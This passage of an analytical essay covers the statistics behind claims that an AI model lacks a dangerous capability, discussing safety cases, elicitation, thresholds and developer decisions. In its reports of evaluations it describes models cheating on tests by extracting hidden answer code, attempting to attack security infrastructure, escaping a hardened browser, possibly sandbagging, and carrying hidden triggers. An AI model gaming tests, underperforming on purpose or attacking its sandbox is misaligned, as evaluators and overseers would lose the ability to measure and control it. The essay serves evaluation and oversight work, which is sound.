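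The method also worked when nobody was attacking the model. The researchers gave a model 100,000 sets of instructions, such as to act as a sales or medical assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power or avoid being shut down. When no instructions in the test sample had produced a probability above 50% of choosing that option, the forecasts of the highest probability were off by 14 percentage points on average.

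In place of the missing trials, the forecast assumes that the most dangerous untested queries lie on the same line as the ten most dangerous ones in the sample. It also requires the queries in use to come from the same source as those in the test, so it solves the problem of scale but not that of changing inputs. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt their queries to the model's replies.

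They could check the line only up to about 1,000 times the size of the test. They expect it to hold for billions of queries, but forecasting from 1,000 queries to a billion extends the line twice as far on a logarithmic scale as they checked. The forecasts also depend on only ten queries and have no error margins. The missing margins are a serious gap for certifying that a capability is absent, because an upper bound has a stated chance of being too low, and these forecasts were too low about a third of the time. At present, the forecasts seem better suited to warning of danger than to ruling it out.

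A model with a hidden trigger would violate the assumption. Its elicitation probabilities on ordinary queries could follow a smooth line that predicts almost no risk, even if a query containing the trigger elicited the dangerous capability every time.

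## How developers and institutes argue that a capability is absent

To argue that a model is safe to release because it lacks a dangerous capability, a developer has to combine test results with assumptions about attackers, elicitation and real use. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out this argument step by step for cyberattacks. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. Engineers already write them for nuclear plants, railways and aircraft. An inability argument is a safety case based on the claim that the model could not do the harm even without safeguards. According to the AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, people make this argument implicitly whenever they use capability tests to show that a system is safe.

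Written out, the argument has five premises:

1. The list of ways the model could cause harm leaves out nothing important.
2. The test tasks are no harder than the harmful tasks they stand for.
3. The model scores below the threshold on the test tasks.
4. The evaluators brought out what the model can do.
5. The result stays true until the next test.

Statistics can directly support only the claim about the score. They can help evaluators check the tasks, the elicitation and how long the result lasts, but they help little with the list of harms.

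Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as true once the evidence supports it, and suggest that later work attach probabilities. Suppose an evaluator is 90 percent sure of each of the argument's five premises. The probability that all five hold is 59 percent if the premises are independent, and could be as low as 50 percent if they are not. If the evaluator runs enough trials to be 99.9 percent sure of the premise about the score, the 59 percent rises only to 66. If any premise is false, the developer is left without an argument that the model is safe, although it may still be.

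### The list of harms and the tasks that stand for them

In the template, each risk model names an attacker, a method and a target. One example is a technical non-expert who uses the AI to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. Evaluators have to test at least the easiest attacks, because an AI that can't help with a basic attack is unlikely to help with a sophisticated one. For unforeseen forms of attack, the developer promises to monitor use after release, revise the safety case and take the AI offline if necessary. Goemans and colleagues concede that harm could occur before the developer responds, and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a model.

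Barnett and Thiergart object that a model may find routes to harm that its evaluators never considered. For example, a language model that has also learned from genomic data might spot biological threats that humans miss. This also weakens the shortcut of testing only the easiest attacks, since evaluators judge difficulty by what people find hard. For misuse, evaluators can reply that they need to consider only the methods attackers would think of, and that security agencies can tell them about methods that are not public.

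Developers could also estimate how many risk models they have missed by having two teams compile lists separately. If one team finds 20 risk models, the other finds 15, and 12 are on both lists, a standard estimate of the total is 20 × 15/12, or 25. Together the teams found 23, so by this estimate they missed about two. But the estimate assumes that the teams miss risk models independently, and two teams of human experts probably overlook many of the same things.

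The template's test tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, which resemble the server task. Barnett and Thiergart point out that failing such a task shows inability only if nobody could do the harmful task without being able to do the test task. Evaluators can choose easier tasks, because failing an easy task is better evidence of inability. But capable models pass easy tasks, and a pass gives the evaluator no evidence that the capability is absent. Goemans and colleagues warn that a developer that wants to release a model may instead be tempted to choose tasks the model does badly.

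A task's difficulty can depend on small details of the setup. Duvenaud (2024), in *Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds*, describes working with a team at Anthropic on sabotage tests. His example is misleading people into believing false facts, which is very easy with a trusting novice and may be very hard with an expert. The team also tried to set thresholds that combined levels of hacking, planning and social engineering, but after months of work felt unable to defend them.

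Goemans and colleagues base their thresholds on human performance. A model crosses the threshold if it raises a non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", so evaluators have to measure how well apprentices do with only an internet search, and that measurement is also subject to chance. If apprentices succeed in 12 of 40 attempts and non-experts with the model succeed in 6 of 40, an evaluator who treats 30 percent as an exact threshold gets a p-value of 2.4 percent, and the model passes. Fisher's exact test, which allows for chance in both scores, gives 9.0 percent, and the model doesn't pass. The AI Security Institute accepts that confidence in an inability argument should fall as scores approach the threshold, but an evaluator who ignores the uncertainty in the human baseline will lower their confidence too late.

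### Elicitation and the time until the next test

Goemans and colleagues want evaluators to bring out what a model can do by improving the prompts, tools and fine-tuning on practice tasks until they see no more spurious failures and further work brings little gain. Barnett and Thiergart think this is not enough, because a plateau in the results may only reflect the methods the evaluators know. Fine-tuning also requires correct examples, which nobody can supply for an ability that no human has. A model that narrowly fails might even learn the missing step from material that a user puts in the prompt.

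In reply, evaluators can measure their procedure's sensitivity with positive controls, set the threshold low enough to leave room for better elicitation, and claim only that attackers could not elicit more than the evaluators did. That last claim depends on keeping the model's weights secure, since an attacker who steals them can fine-tune the model as the evaluators did.

In 2024 Goemans and colleagues thought that models at the time were very unlikely to be capable of deliberate underperformance. METR (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. Evaluators can no longer dismiss deliberate underperformance so easily, although these findings don't show that GPT-5.6 Sol engaged in it.

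Even a correct result expires, because developers train new models and users find better ways to use old ones. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, modelled how late a testing programme notices that AI systems have crossed a threshold. They place all dangers on a single scale. If the tests are equally sensitive along the whole scale, the chance of detecting that the best system has crossed the threshold is

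1 − e^(−kd),

where d is how far past the threshold the system is and k is the sensitivity of the tests per unit of that distance. At the moment of crossing, d is zero and so is the chance of detection. It reaches 95 percent when kd is about 3, as in the rule of three. If systems advance steadily and k is 0.5 per month of progress, the testers have an even chance of noticing 1.4 months after the crossing and a 95 percent chance after six months. The value of k here is invented, and Bova and colleagues admit that measuring it accurately will usually be difficult.

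Developers hope for earlier warning from precursors, weaker abilities that they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody can show that precursors will appear first, or early enough. An improvement in elicitation could reveal both kinds of ability at once. Testing more often and giving each finding an expiry date seems a reasonable way to address misuse, but it doesn't help with a misaligned model that causes harm during training or internal use, before the scheduled test.

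### Two decisions that presumed the capability was present

Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 covers uplift trials, expert red-teaming, virology tasks, attempts to evade the screening of DNA orders, and several other biology tests. This evidence, including the small uplift trial, was far from enough to certify statistically that the capability was absent. The threshold also uses the phrase "significantly assist", which gives no number to compare with an upper bound on uplift. Anthropic therefore relied largely on judgement and, because doubt remained, applied the stricter safeguards.

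OpenAI made a similar decision about GPT-6 Astra in August 2026. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from only a high-level goal. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra was at this level. It cited internal evaluations from the previous few days and expert assessments, but gave no scores, numbers of trials or intervals.

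The documentation is thin, but a developer needs less evidence to say it "cannot rule out" a capability than to claim the capability is absent. OpenAI tightened its security controls and paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) adds that the framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards.

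Less than four weeks later, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did meet the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests how well a model writes attacks that use known flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent ones. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

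These successes prove that the model can do such things at least sometimes. OpenAI still needed judgement to generalise from a browser and an operating system to "many" critical systems. It also told readers that the condition meant working without a person guiding each step, which is a little weaker than "without human intervention".

In the same post, OpenAI describes testing whether its models would attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving a very hard assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did. Since OpenAI doesn't say how many tests it ran, readers can't calculate an upper bound on Astra's rate. The bound would be 13.9 percent for 20 tests and 1 percent for 299.

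### A decision that the capability was absent

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 1, 2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2, its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, because it judged that the model could not replace the rare expertise a well-resourced team would need to design and deploy such a weapon.

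The case that the capability was absent rested mostly on red-teaming, in which the model failed to provide good strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical guidance. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. Even if all three had found the model useless, and were a random sample of such experts, the one-sided 95 percent upper confidence bound on the share who would find it useful would be 63 percent.

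One of the automated tests, on designing RNA sequences, may also have given the model too few resources. Human participants had two to three hours. The model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a million tokens, which would cost about $50, compared with several hundred dollars for a specialist's time. Anthropic has disclosed no outside assessment of its conclusion about these weapons.

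The conclusion is probably right, but these tests could have missed the capability, so failing them is limited evidence that it is absent. In June, Anthropic described the same judgement about Mythos 5 as much less clear than for earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. That doubt carries over to Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic judged in July by comparison with Mythos 5. Small increases can also add up over a series of comparisons. If a developer accepts each new model as long as it is no more than 10 percent more capable than the last, the tenth new model could be 2.6 times as capable as the original even though every model passed its comparison.

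This reliance on judgement followed a change in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets its thresholds. According to *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, version 3.0 puts less emphasis on ruling thresholds in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk. Mythos Preview scored at or near the maximum on many of the tests. Such scores can't show that a model is below a threshold, so an evaluator who presumes that the capability is present would have to say "cannot rule out". Anthropic did take the cautious side on known weapons and considered that threshold likely crossed.

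### When the scoring rule decides the estimate

METR summarises a model's ability by its 50 percent time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate of the model's time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores such attempts.

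| How METR scores cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | – |

Each interval reflects only the uncertainty that remains after METR chooses a scoring rule. Suppose a time horizon of 100 hours would be dangerous. The interval of 5 to 40 hours excludes it, but the interval of 13 to 11,400 hours doesn't.

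METR's standard practice is to score cheating as failure, which makes sense when the goal is to show that a model has an ability. When the goal is to show that the ability is absent, this scoring can understate the risk, because a model that cheats might also have been able to do the task honestly. Suppose a model fails in 289 of 299 trials and cheats in the other ten. The upper bound on its success rate is 0.997 percent if cheating counts as failure, 1.03 percent if those trials are left out, and 5.6 percent if cheating counts as success. An evaluator who wants to certify a rate below 1 percent should use the 5.6 percent figure, or fix the tasks and run them again.

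METR considered none of its three estimates robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, and says it based this conclusion on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. But a trend is weak evidence that a particular model is not well above it, and the scores came from the company under evaluation. OpenAI also had to approve the published report. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, but it tells readers not to rely on the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

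The claim is much easier to make when the measurement works, as an earlier report shows. METR estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, and judged the model a low-risk improvement on earlier ones. This conclusion depended on judgement too, because METR relied on its previous finding that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to be dangerous. But a reader who disagreed could compare the upper estimate of 350 minutes with their own threshold.

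### Who should set the threshold

Developers currently write most of these thresholds themselves, and they can change them. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, from ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in company documents, describes one such change. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold had concerned help to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Under the new wording, a model crosses it only if it could substitute for world-leading specialists through the whole development of a novel weapon. Anthropic called this a clarification, but the new threshold looks harder to cross, and a company that wants to release a model has an incentive to make it harder.

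Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose that a public authority, rather than developers, set the highest acceptable probability of failure and the range of inputs to which it applies. Testers would then calculate an upper bound on the system's failure rate and certify the system only if the bound was no higher than the permitted level. Levy and Perl compare setting this level to setting a speed limit, which also reflects a decision about how many accidents society will tolerate in return for mobility.

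Levy and Perl's statistical method is a poor fit for dangerous capabilities. It estimates how often small random changes to an input, such as glare in a camera image, make a neural network misclassify it, and it excludes deliberate attacks. It also assumes that certain confidence scores follow a normal curve, an assumption that often fails when the changes are typing errors in text for a language model.

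Levy and Perl's main example, certifying the vision system of an automatic car brake, is also impractical. They want to certify a failure probability of one in a billion with a bound from Hoeffding's inequality. At the 99 percent confidence they mention elsewhere, this would take about 2.3 billion billion images even if the system never failed. The exact bound would take 4.6 billion images. They also claim that a later re-test either confirms or defeats a certificate, but a re-test can fail by chance. A model with a 0.1 percent success rate would fail the 299-trial test 26 percent of the time.

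The separation of roles still seems right. Goemans and colleagues chose a threshold in words because they thought that linking test results to a number for overall risk would suggest more rigour than the methods have. An authority could avoid that by setting p0 for a named test, with a stated budget for each attempt, and explaining which harm it had in mind. Duvenaud's team reasoned in this way, scaling up from single interactions to the hundreds of thousands in a year of deployment and then working back to a threshold. If there were 200,000 interactions a year and the limit were one success a year on average, p0 would be 0.0005 percent, and certification would take about 599,000 trials without a success.

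Existing rules don't set an acceptable level of risk. According to Levy and Perl, the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document their risk management, accuracy and robustness, but doesn't specify what form the evidence must take. In its voluntary risk management framework, NIST, the US standards agency, asks organisations to define how much risk they will tolerate before they interpret any measurements. Levy and Perl want the same order, but NIST leaves the amount to each organisation. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, governments agreed to work together on thresholds for AI.

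### The cost of precaution

Astra illustrates why developers should presume that a dangerous capability is present. OpenAI tightened its controls when it was unsure whether the model had the capability, and then found that it did. If OpenAI had waited for proof, it would have spent the weeks in between developing a Critical model under weaker security. One case doesn't show how often such doubt proves justified, but OpenAI couldn't have known in advance whether the model had the capability.

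Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to require developers to publish and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, with outside experts reviewing them, and to halt development where the justification is inadequate. They see no current way to justify the assumption that testing has drawn out the full capabilities of a model that might act on its own, so this rule would stop the development of any model for which autonomous action is a serious concern, however well it did on the tests. People who think the danger is great enough will accept this, but regulators can't use a test that every model fails to determine which models are more dangerous, and developers have no reason to test more carefully if their models will fail anyway.

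OpenAI warned that the safeguards on Astra would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity and tasks that don't appear to involve security. Developers who can't show that a model is below a threshold may also be tempted to reword the threshold or rely on overall judgement.

A more workable rule is that a developer who cannot rule out a capability should strengthen its safeguards, and halt only if those are inadequate. Anthropic did this with Opus 4 and OpenAI with Astra. The developer then needs a safety case based on its safeguards instead of the capability's absence. *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, describes one in which testers attack the safeguards to estimate how much effort it takes to get past them. The developer then puts that estimate into a model of how much the AI would help attackers.

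A developer that relies on safeguards, rather than on the absence of a capability, has to show that the safeguards work. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests designed to get round its restrictions on cyberattacks. If attempts were independent, someone with ten tries would get past the refusals at least once 59 percent of the time, and OpenAI would have to rely on its other layers of protection. The AI Security Institute points out that a developer relying on safeguards against misuse also still has to argue that the model isn't capable enough to cause harm intentionally.
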